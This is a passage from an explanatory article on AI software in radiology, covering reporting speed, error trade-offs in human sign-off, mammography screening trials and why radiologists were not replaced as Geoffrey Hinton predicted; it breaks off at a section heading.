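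The radiologists probably spent less time looking, as well as less time writing. If they had looked and deliberated for as long as before, writing would have had to take up 88 of the original 120 seconds, or 108 for normal X-rays, but a report on a normal chest X-ray can be a few stock sentences.

Part of the saving may come from how the study was run. The hospital's image archive timed the first round and the AI platform timed the second, so the two timings may not have started and stopped at the same points. The radiologists had also reported every X-ray once before the second round, and the study required them to use the reporting tool, which hospitals usually leave optional.

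The study did not measure accuracy. Radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings from 492 reports (46.7%) and added a finding to 33 (3.1%), which the researchers interpret as continued vigilance. The removals show that radiologists considered the findings on the list, but only the additions show that they found something elsewhere in the image. Without an independent reading, nobody knows how many additions there should have been. In the English mammography experiment, too, readers were better at dismissing the software's false marks than at finding the cancers it had missed.

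In the study, average turnaround time fell 91%, from 876 minutes to 82. The researchers measured it from the start of a reading session and warn against treating it as a patient's wait. Radiologists had an average of about 130 X-rays each, which would take a little over four hours at two minutes per X-ray. Yet in the first round, half of the X-rays went unopened for more than 11 hours, so the turnaround times probably include time the radiologists spent on other work.

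### Lung nodules in Rotterdam and Beijing

Software that finds and measures lung nodules (small spots in the lung) could save time on measuring and on comparing old scans with new ones. Researchers at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam compared 19,190 chest CT scans from the year before the hospital installed such a program with 20,133 from the year after. According to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*, the median time from opening a scan to approving the report fell 14.6%, from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes. Chest imaging specialists saved the most time, at 25%. The researchers estimated that the hospital saved about half of one radiologist's working time a year.

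The median time rose by 7.1% for emergency department scans. One likely reason is that emergency physicians usually order a chest CT to look for something other than nodules, such as a blood clot or an injury. The software would then give the radiologist nodules to check without helping with the main task. The largest saving, 41%, was in scans timed to the patient's heartbeat, which doctors mainly use to examine the heart and aorta. It is not obvious why nodule software would help most with those, so something else may have changed between the two years.

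A study of two Beijing hospitals by Liu, Wu and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026), seems to contradict the Dutch result. The researchers analysed 185,044 CT reports, including 78,701 chest reports for which the nodule software could have been used. The rest, mostly of head and abdominal scans, served as a comparison. After the hospitals introduced the software, the time to draft a chest report rose from 6.79 to 7.58 minutes, while the time for other scans barely changed. After adjustment, the researchers estimated that AI added 0.86 minutes per report.

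That average combines opposite results from the two hospitals. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, chest reports took 0.90 minutes longer relative to other scans, though the difference could be due to chance. At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, they took 1.37 minutes less, and the saving reached 2.66 minutes by the second year. Weighted by the number of reports, the two results average to a saving of about 0.3 minutes.

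The pooled figure probably shows an increase in time because the mix of hospitals changed. Anzhen's radiologists were slower at chest reports to begin with, at 9.22 minutes against 6.09. Anzhen supplied 21% of the chest reports from before the software and 75% of those from after it, because it had adopted the software more than two years earlier. A larger share of reports from the slower hospital can raise the average even if the software saves time there. The pooled increase is therefore poor evidence that AI slows radiologists down.

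The difference between the hospitals is more informative. Anzhen's radiologists were more senior and had longer to get used to the software, and Liu and colleagues suggest that less experienced staff spend time rechecking its results at first. The study timed only the junior radiologists who drafted the reports, so it does not show whether the senior radiologists who finalised them also saved time or had more to correct.

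### Why the studies disagree

Earlier studies also give mixed results. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 studies of AI in clinical use. Of the 33 that measured time, 22 reported that AI saved time, and the saving was statistically significant in 13 of those. But three separate analyses that pooled comparable studies, 12 in all, found no significant effect. For CT reading times, the plausible range for the pooled effect ran from a large saving to a substantial loss, so it is unclear whether AI helps.

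Only one of the 45 non-randomised studies had a low risk of bias, and more than half of all 48 studies had a declared or potential conflict of interest. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, a 2025 review by the same group, found a similar split, with 22 of 31 studies reporting better efficiency, seven no change and two worse efficiency.

Studies disagree partly because they time different things. In one study in the 2024 review, triage software for brain bleeds cut the median wait before reading from about 16 minutes to 12, while reading time rose from about five minutes to six, an increase that could be due to chance. Studies also test software that does different jobs. In another study, radiologists read 3D mammograms in 30 seconds with AI and 64 without it, whereas residents who used AI on CT scans took about a minute longer.

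The review's last search was in May 2023, so it covers software that detects, outlines or sorts, but not newer programs that draft reports. These are more likely to save time because they remove a task, but the best evidence for them still comes from a few non-randomised studies.

### Pressure to read faster

Radiologists were short of time before drafting software arrived. A widely repeated estimate is that a radiologist must interpret one image every three to four seconds. McDonald, Schwartz and colleagues calculated it by counting CT and MRI images at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota from 1999 to 2010 and dividing by the minutes in an eight-hour day (*Academic Radiology*, 2015). The figure describes one large centre more than 15 years ago, and radiologists scroll through a CT scan as a stack instead of studying its images one by one. It measures image volume and is only weak evidence of how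 long radiologists spent looking.

Imaging volume has kept growing. Natoe AI (2026), a company that sells remote readings and so benefits from a shortage of radiologists, says that American imaging is growing by nearly 5% a year and training programmes by 2%. It also cites a projection by the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute that the shortage will last until 2055. If the number of radiologists grew as slowly as the training programmes, each would have about a third more work after ten years.

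Payment per reading adds to the pressure. Medicare's 2026 fee for a chest X-ray is $8.47, so a radiologist who takes two minutes for each one brings in about $254 an hour. At the Singapore median of 32 seconds, that would rise to about $950. A department on a fixed budget has less reason to want this speed, unless it has a long queue.

*Radiologist burnout* warns that efficiency gains have a limit, and compares radiologists to people running ever faster on a treadmill. Managers decide whether a saved minute goes to another study or to a longer look at the same one. AuntMinnie reported that Tae Iwasawa, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the Rotterdam study, wants departments to use the saved time to write richer reports, rather than to read more scans with fewer radiologists.

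Some American companies have now built their practices around drafts written by software. At Natoe AI, software drafts a report before the radiologist opens the case, and a board-certified radiologist signs every report. The largest example is Radiology Partners, a network of practices whose radiologists use software from the related company Mosaic. *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* (Mosaic Clinical Technologies, November 2026) gives the software's share of the reports they sign on a typical day as 75%. In the standard version, the radiologist still dictates the findings, and the software arranges them and writes the impression. An experimental version also drafts the findings from the images, and by late October it had done so for nearly eight million examinations under a research protocol.

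These are companies' own announcements, and they don't show whether radiologists are rushing. If all 2,200 radiologists on Mosaic's software worked on a day with 100,000 reports, each would sign about 45 on average, or one every ten minutes or so in an eight-hour shift. But some would be off that day, and the average mixes X-rays that take a minute or two with scans that take half an hour.

### What happens to errors at higher speed

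The most direct experiment on speed involved no AI. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The radiologists made major misses in six of 60 scans at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at the faster speed. Five radiologists and ten extra misses are too few to establish an exact rate, but the increase is what one would expect.

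Long workdays also appear to reduce accuracy. Krupinski and colleagues (2010), in *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, asked 40 radiologists and residents to look for fractures before and after a day of clinical reading. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, examined 2.9 million readings and found more major discrepancies on longer and busier shifts. Busy shifts may bring sicker patients, so volume may not be the only cause.

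Drafting software might weaken the link between speed and error, because a radiologist who saves 50 seconds of dictation can report more X-rays an hour without rushing any of them, and may be less tired by evening. Yesil (2026), in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, summarises an evaluation of Aidoc's drafting software on more than 20,000 CT and X-ray images, in which clinicians made significantly fewer major errors with drafts. If that result holds up, drafts can improve reports overall, but it would not show that radiologists are still careful when a draft is wrong and the queue is long. Testing that would take an experiment that varied both reading speed and draft accuracy.

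### The fastest honest pace

In the three-minute example, the radiologist can report 20 X-rays an hour. Suppose drafting software removes the 50 seconds of dictation, but the radiologist needs 25 seconds instead of 20 to read the draft, correct it and sign. Looking still takes 90 seconds and deciding 20, so each X-ray takes 135 seconds and the radiologist can report about 27 an hour.

A radiologist who looks at each X-ray for the usual 90 seconds can report at most 40 an hour, even if deciding and correcting take no time. One who signs 60 an hour has at most a minute for each on average. That radiologist may have given every X-ray no more than two-thirds of the usual look, or given 40 a full look and 20 none. At 32 seconds each, the radiologist would sign about 112 an hour, and at least 72 of those X-rays could not have had the full 90 seconds.

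The 90 seconds is an average, and a department would have to measure its own average reading time without AI, for similar patients. A clear chest X-ray from a healthy 25-year-old takes less time to read than the man's, which has a spot and has to be compared with an older X-ray. A radiologist who reports an unusually high number of simple X-rays might therefore be working honestly at 50 an hour.

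The software could also reduce the time radiologists spend examining images. If a program were excellent at finding collapsed lungs, a radiologist might reasonably stop searching for them and spend the time on nodules. The hospital would then be relying on the software alone to find collapsed lungs, even though a radiologist had signed the report. A report that implied a complete reading by a physician would be misleading.

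### What time stamps can prove

Hospitals already record when a radiologist opens a study and signs the report. These times are better evidence that a reading was too short than that it was careful. A radiologist who approves a 300-image CT scan 30 seconds after first opening it had, on average, a tenth of a second for each image. If the scan was open for 20 minutes, the radiologist may have studied it throughout or been on the phone for most of that time.

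A single short reading time can also have an innocent explanation, such as a radiologist reopening a scan only to submit a finished report. Liu and colleagues removed 6,287 reports with drafting times under 30 seconds, 3.2% of their original set, because they thought these were mostly system artefacts. Equally quick approvals were part of the Justice Department's case against The Radiology Group. Telling an artefact from an inadequate review requires a pattern across many reports, and preferably other records for the same scans.

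The number of images a radiologist signs in a day is harder to explain away than individual time stamps. A radiologist who signs 400 chest X-rays in an eight-hour shift can spend an average of at most 72 seconds on each. This calculation needs only the number of signatures and the length of the shift, so it would still work where viewing records are incomplete, as Rajashakher Reddy's lawyers argued his were. It doesn't work if the radiologist also worked unrecorded hours at home.

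Viewing logs can also record which images appeared on the screen, whether the radiologist scrolled to the end of the scan, and whether the older X-ray was opened. If the older X-ray was never opened, a report that calls the spot "unchanged" relies on the draft or the old report. But a log cannot show whether the radiologist noticed what was on the screen. Eye tracking cannot show this either, because a reader can look straight at a cancer and dismiss it, as some may have done in the English mammography experiment.

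## Does a human reader make an accurate AI more accurate?

A radiologist who studies every image can still make an accurate program's results worse, because some of their changes will replace a right answer with a wrong one. Sign-off lowers the error rate only if the radiologist corrects more errors than they introduce.

### The break-even point

Suppose a program is wrong in a share e of cases. The signer corrects a share d of its errors and wrongly overturns a share o of its correct results. The final errors are the ones the signer leaves in place plus the ones the signer adds:

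final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)o

The signer therefore helps only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × o.

In the Cologne mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the program's errors, and inexperienced ones corrected 19.8%. If a program gets 3% of 1,000 reports wrong, a signer would fix about 14 of the 30 wrong reports at the first rate and six at the second. The signer would cancel that gain by introducing errors into the same number of the 970 correct reports, which is about 1.4% of them at the first rate and 0.6% at the second. The correction rates come from a laboratory, so they are poor estimates of what signers catch in hospitals.

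The Cologne radiologists also rejected far more correct suggestions than these limits allow, 17.7% among the very experienced and 20.3% among the inexperienced. If the very experienced readers performed the same way with a program that is wrong 3% of the time, the final error rate would be about 19%. That overstates the harm, because many disagreements over a BI-RADS category would not affect the patient. But a program with a 3% error rate produces 32 right results for every wrong one, so a signer can wrongly change very few of them before adding more errors than they fix.

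The formula also gives every error equal weight, although missing a cancer is worse than recalling a healthy woman. In the earlier breast-screening example, the software cleared 8,955 women and missed nine cancers. A signer who caught four of the nine could recall at most four healthy women without increasing total errors. If one missed cancer counted as much as 50 false alarms, the signer could recall 200 healthy women and still break even. Choosing that ratio is a value judgement that no experiment can settle.

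### What radiologists did with good predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists read X-rays more accurately when they receive predictions from a program that is better than most of them. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read images remotely for American hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the program's probability for each condition, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers took the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

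The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the program's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the program gave a condition a very low probability and fell when its prediction was uncertain. Access to the clinical history, which the program was not given, reduced their errors by 4%.

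The researchers attribute the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the program's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own nearly full weight. They also treated the program's opinion as independent of theirs, although both were based on the same X-ray.

The second mistake can harm patients. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a hazy patch on one patient's X-ray leads the radiologist to raise the estimate to 40%. The program detects the same patch and also gives 40%. If the program has used no other evidence, its result adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 40%. A radiologist who treated the two estimates as independent and gave both full weight would count the patch twice and arrive at 80%. With the low weight that radiologists actually gave the program, the estimate would be just over 50%, which is still too high and might lead to an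 unnecessary scan.

Radiologists who underweight the program overturn some of its correct results, which raises o in the formula. Counting shared evidence twice can make them more confident in an error they share with the program, which lowers d. These two mistakes also help reconcile the experiment with the ones in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions too readily, because people can give advice too little weight overall and still follow it when it is wrong.

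The researchers offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference. They also considered whether fear of liability made radiologists willing to raise an estimate on the program's advice but not to lower one. The data did not fit this explanation, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the program was confident that nothing was wrong. Neither result is strong evidence about accountability for a signed report, since no patient could sue.

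None of the patients in the experiment had an earlier X-ray, so the radiologists could not use one of their main advantages, comparing a new image with an old one. The radiologist who reads the coughing man's X-ray can do this. The AI was an academic program from 2019 that gave probabilities instead of draft reports. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions apply to generative AI.

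Even an ideal combination of the program and a radiologist would have been only modestly more accurate than the program alone, scoring 0.88 rather than 0.85 on a scale from 0.5 to 1.

### Choosing better signers

If some radiologists reliably gained from AI, a hospital could have them sign the reports. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for such radiologists among 140 participants in the same experiment, using 15 findings on chest X-rays. On an error scale from 0 to 100, the effect of AI ranged from 1.4 points less error for one radiologist to 1.3 points more for another. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

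Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Weaker readers did not reliably gain more than stronger ones either. They can appear to gain more if skill and improvement are measured on the same patients, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on one set of X-rays will probably do better on a second reading of them, with or without AI. The pattern disappeared when the researchers measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. The accuracy of the AI's predictions mattered more, and wrong predictions made radiologists worse.

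A department therefore cannot assume that its most senior radiologists are the best at checking AI drafts. Seniority did help in the Cologne experiment, but only five of the readers were very experienced. The department would have to test each radiologist who signs, using planted wrong drafts to measure d and planted correct drafts to measure o.

### MASAI: one radiologist instead of two

Screening trials can show how AI and radiologists perform together on real patients. Sweden's MASAI trial compared AI-supported screening with the usual reading by two radiologists. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, images that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two.

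The trial therefore kept the first human reading for every woman and removed the second for most. This cut readings by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The gain in sensitivity came from invasive cancers, not the earliest cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

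The headline result, on cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, was less certain than the publicity suggested. Lund University reports 12% fewer of these cancers (82 against 93), but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's rule allowed a rise of up to 20%.

MASAI is strong evidence that AI can replace most second readers. It cannot show how much the remaining radiologist contributes, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the software alone.

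ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial in which AI acted as a third reader, comes closer, because the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women. According to the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and the software alone found 2% fewer. On these figures, adding a radiologist to the software raised the number of cancers found by about 6%, though the margins of error overlap.

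The word "alone" also needs qualifying, because the software replaced only the first look at the images. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that images the software flagged went to a consensus conference, where radiologists decide whom to recall.

### PRAIM: what two radiologists added to a "normal" result

In Germany's PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every mammogram, and a consensus conference decided on recalls. Vara cites the study in support of its software, which is now certified to clear some mammograms on its own. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how 119 radiologists at 12 sites chose, for each examination, whether to use Vara's viewer. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

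With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so about half of the difference comes from a statistical adjustment. The adjustment was needed because some radiologists read the images tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the suspicious cases in the group without AI. The adjustment is reasonable, but a randomised trial would not have needed it. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that might never have harmed the woman.

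PRAIM provides data for one side of the break-even formula. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists read those too.

| Examinations the software tagged normal | At least one reader used Vara's viewer | Neither reader used it |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Women recalled without cancer, per cancer found | 94 | 45 |

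In the group with AI, radiologists found one cancer in about 7,700 examinations that the software had called normal. If both readers took the average of 39 seconds per examination, they spent about 168 hours reading for each cancer. By a simple count of errors, the radiologists made the software's results much worse. Their reading was worthwhile if finding one cancer justifies both the radiologists' time and recalling between 45 and 94 women who do not have cancer.

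Radiologists without the "normal" tag found cancers in these images at nearly twice the rate of those who could see it. Automation bias is a possible reason, but those with the tag recalled slightly more women, not fewer. The radiologists also chose which images to read in which viewer, and the numbers of cancers are small, so chance or a different mix of cases could explain the gap.

Nobody can yet calculate d from these figures. The radiologists found 45 cancers that the software had called normal, but the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed will appear only over two to three years of follow-up.

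Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would have happened if no radiologist had read the images tagged normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the main analysis, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. In the study itself, radiologists read every woman's images.

### The trial that is still missing

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned women to have software alone clear their low-risk mammograms and then followed them to see who developed cancer. Researchers have studied that arrangement on old images, in models such as PRAIM's, or alongside ordinary double reading of the same women's mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026), an editorial, describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. If radiologists had read only the images that the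 software rated high-risk, human readings would have fallen by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found.

The largest trial under way, Britain's EDITH, won't settle the question because it won't test AI without a human reader. It began recruiting in November 2026 and aims to include nearly 700,000 women. It tests whether most mammograms need only one specialist instead of two, and NHS England's cancer director promises in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist". According to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, in one part of the trial the software grades the images before the specialist reads them, and in another it examines them afterwards. Comparing the two could show whether the order of reading affects how well people check software.

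### Dividing the work

If radiologists combine their own judgement with AI badly, hospitals could stop asking them to do so. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which arrangement would have been best for each X-ray in their experiment. When the AI was confident, it usually did best alone. When it was unsure, a radiologist usually did best without seeing its prediction. Even where missing a disease was very harmful, the best arrangement involved radiologists in only about half the cases, mostly working without AI.

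Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher who worked on both chest X-ray experiments, and the physician Eric Topol made a similar proposal in a 2025 editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) quotes Rajpurkar as saying that radiologists are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". He and Topol suggest three ways to separate the roles:

- **AI first.** The software prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the images.
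- **Doctor first.** The radiologist interprets the images, and the software then writes the report or suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** The software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

Only case allocation leaves some patients' images unread by a radiologist. In the other two, a radiologist interprets every image without a draft to approve.

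PRAIM tested something close to the doctor-first approach. Vara's software alerted radiologists only after they had judged a mammogram normal, and only if it had classified the image as highly suspicious. It issued 2,233 alerts. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. To correct these misses, radiologists only had to reconsider an image the software had flagged, not notice a cancer it had overlooked. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also cancers, and in some cases the second radiologist might have flagged the mammogram anyway.

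Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to try these arrangements in pilot programmes and publish the results, including the failures. They also propose independent bodies to certify AI for clinical use, because they think the FDA cannot judge how software fits into a hospital's work.

### Objections to letting software take whole cases

Rare findings are the most serious problem outside breast screening. The software's confidence applies only to the conditions it was designed to find. A program could be almost certain that a chest X-ray shows no pneumonia and be unable to detect a broken rib. Agarwal and colleagues considered one condition at a time, so their calculation does not address this problem. Average error rates can also hide failures on rare diseases. If a condition affected one patient in 10,000 and the program missed it every time, its overall error rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage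 points. Radiologists miss rare diseases too, but they can recognise conditions the program was never trained to detect. The problem is less serious in screening mammography, which aims to find one disease.

The cut-off that decides which cases the software handles can become unreliable over time. Google's mammography system performed well on 115,973 past examinations from five British screening services. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when the system ran at 12 sites without affecting patients' care, the new images differed enough to require new thresholds. A hospital that had already stopped reading the images the software cleared would have learned this late. Signing every report would not have revealed it either, as with the faulty software update discussed earlier. A better safeguard is for radiologists to read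 a random sample of the cleared images without seeing the software's result.

The mix of patients affects how often someone the software clears actually has the disease. In the breast-screening example, about one cleared woman in 1,000 had cancer. If the same program examined a group in which 6% had cancer instead of 0.6%, about one cleared woman in 95 would have it. The share of images the software could clear would also change. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of such programs, found that this share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, depending largely on whether researchers had sampled the general population or people already likely to be ill. Each hospital would therefore have to set and test the cut-off on its own patients.

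Radiologists could **lose skill** at reading the cases that remain, because they would see fewer normal images and trainees would have less chance to learn how much healthy people vary. Agarwal and colleagues add that radiologists may read differently once they know the software has sent them only the difficult cases, and the prevalence effect in the Swedish experiment suggests the same. But dividing cases might protect skill better than assistance does, because radiologists would keep reading some images without AI.

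These objections support allocating cases slowly and for narrow uses. They don't show that having a radiologist read every case is safer, because radiologists working with AI also make errors, and time spent on normal images leaves less for difficult ones.

### Which signatures make a report more accurate

A radiologist adds most by reviewing the results that the software flags. In the breast-screening example, a radiologist who correctly cleared half of the 994 false alarms would spare 497 healthy women a recall. If the radiologist also wrongly cleared three of the 51 women with cancer, the result would still be a clear gain, even if each missed cancer counted as much as 50 false alarms.

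A radiologist can also improve accuracy by using information the software lacks. For the man with the cough, that could be the X-ray from two years ago, his symptoms or what his doctor says in a call. A radiologist can also help when the software is unsure, provided they form an opinion before seeing its answer.

A radiologist's signature adds little accuracy to results that a well-tested program confidently calls normal. In PRAIM, two radiologists who actually read those images found one cancer in several thousand, and a radiologist who approves reassuring drafts at a glance would probably find fewer. The signature still gives each patient a named physician to hold responsible. A screening programme could provide that accountability more cheaply by naming one physician to answer for all the results its software clears, with the authority to switch the software off and enough time to read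 a sample of the images.

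## Why were radiologists not replaced as predicted?

Hospitals still have a radiologist read almost every image, including many that software might be able to clear alone. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that software would soon outperform radiologists and concluded that people should stop training new radiologists. Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists and thousands of unfilled radiology jobs.

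### The forecast and Hinton's later views

At a Toronto conference that the podcast Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." (Deep learning trains software on large numbers of examples instead of giving it rules.) According to the longer quotation in *Is the singularity near*, he expected this because software would gain far more experience than a person could. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. A resident who was in college at the time recalled in The New Republic that articles announcing the end of radiology filled the late 2010s.

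The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, the AI researchers on stage with Hinton, did not object. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction that software could do the diagnostic task was about machine learning, which was Hinton's subject. The advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors would order, and what regulators, insurers and courts would allow.

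By 2025 Hinton thought he had spoken too broadly. He said in an email that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, as Lohr reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025). He expected that in a few years AI and a radiologist together would interpret most medical images.

Hinton was more critical of himself in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), where he gave two reasons why it had been "a bad prediction". First, demand for health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans when radiologists read them faster and more cheaply. Second, he had based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and had found work that consisted only of interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists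 advising on a few tricky ones, but he said he didn't know whether there would be more radiologists or fewer.

### Jobs, pay and workload since 2016

American hospitals did not take the advice and have increased the number of training posts in diagnostic radiology. The National Resident Matching Program, which places medical graduates in training posts, listed 1,129 of these posts in 2022, 1,208 in 2025 and 1,239 in 2026 (AuntMinnie, 2026). Graduates filled about 98% of the 2026 posts.

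Interest among students has been less steady. APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors, found 15.5% fewer applicants than in 2023, an unusually competitive year. But *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, by Futela, Malhotra and colleagues, found that applicants increased by 9.4% between 2020 and 2025, while posts increased by 11.3%. According to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025), one radiologist suspects that uncertainty about AI is putting some students off.

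Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to Medscape figures that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told him that the number of active American radiologists had grown by about 10% in ten years, though this is not an official count. The recruiting site RadBoard.io found 7,469 open jobs in May 2026, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. RadBoard.io has an interest in publicising a shortage, but the increase in pay suggests that the shortage is real.

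Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*, reports that radiologists' case loads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Evidence on how many radiologists use AI is weaker. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate of 48% but doesn't say which country or group it covers. Mousa also cites a 2025 survey in which only 19% of respondents who had begun to use AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. American practices have since widely adopted drafting software, so both figures are probably out of date.

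Some hospitals have expanded both their use of AI and their staff. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models across all its departments, and its radiology department has a 40-person AI team. The department has also grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400 radiologists, according to Lohr. Mayo is a rich institution that attracts patients from far away, so its hiring is a poor guide to what an ordinary hospital would do.

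### Narrow tools that do worse at new hospitals

One explanation for why radiologists were not replaced is that the software couldn't do their reading. According to Mousa, most products are narrow, and about 60% of models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American imaging.

Products also tend to do worse outside the hospital that supplied their training images, with accuracy falling by as much as 20 percentage points. Of the 2024 models whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. Accuracy falls partly because developers leave out blurred or dark images and cases on which experts disagree, so the software learns mostly from easy cases. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave on a scan.

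Breast screening can test this explanation, because it looks for one disease and has some of the best-tested software. If narrow tools were the only obstacle, human reading should have fallen most there. Trials have reduced it, by 46% in a British one and by nearly as much in MASAI, but both did so by replacing most or all of the second readings. American programmes usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, and they have kept that radiologist. Narrow tools are a good explanation of why a hospital still needs a radiologist for an abdominal CT, which can show dozens of diseases, but they don't explain well why one is still needed for mammography.

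The explanation also implies that demand for radiologists should weaken as software starts to draft whole reports. That software is too new for employment figures to show whether demand has weakened.

### How much of the job is reading

Radiologists also advise other doctors, supervise scans, teach and perform procedures. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If that share were typical, software that did all the reading would still leave them almost two-thirds of their work.

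However, a reader who commented on Mousa's article pointed out that the figure can mislead, because the rest of the day included meals, personal time, teaching and procedures such as guiding a catheter through an artery. Many radiologists do little or no teaching and few procedures. Conversations with colleagues took up only 17.8% of the time.

Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averaged what appears to be the same study with another that followed a single trainee. He found that performing and interpreting studies took 66.7% of radiologists' time, while communicating with patients took 0.2%, or about one minute in an eight-hour day. Even his average probably understates the time spent reading by radiologists like Hinton's student. Jeff Chang, who co-founded Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift.

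Medicare payments also suggest that radiologists' work is mostly reading scans. Asharq Al-Awsat reports on a November 2026 study in *NEJM AI*, in which Dan Zeltzer and colleagues sorted about $45 billion of Medicare payments to physicians by whether the service needed a physical act, which would be a barrier to automation. They found that 96% of payments in diagnostic radiology were for services without this barrier, compared with 10% in orthopaedic surgery. They did not test whether software could perform these services. Payments also overstate the share of time spent reading, because radiologists usually earn no separate fee for calling a surgeon about a scan.

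The clearest test would be to compare radiologists who work remotely and do almost nothing but read images with hospital radiologists who have other duties. If those duties were protecting the profession, remote jobs should disappear first. The vacancy figures above do not separate the two groups, but remote-reading companies still complain that they cannot find enough radiologists. Other duties may soften the effect of AI in future, but they do not explain why radiologists who only read images still have work.

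Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist quoted by Willison, doubts the approach of dividing jobs into tasks. He knows of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI, yet the workforce is growing, so he thinks this model of work may be missing something. *Reconfiguring work* (2026) similarly objects that a list of tasks does not capture how radiologists must combine images with a patient's history and manage uncertainty. But Narayanan's premise about radiologists' performance is too strong, because in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, radiologists usually did better without AI on the cases where the AI was unsure, and those cases are a large part of the job.

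### More scans as reading gets faster

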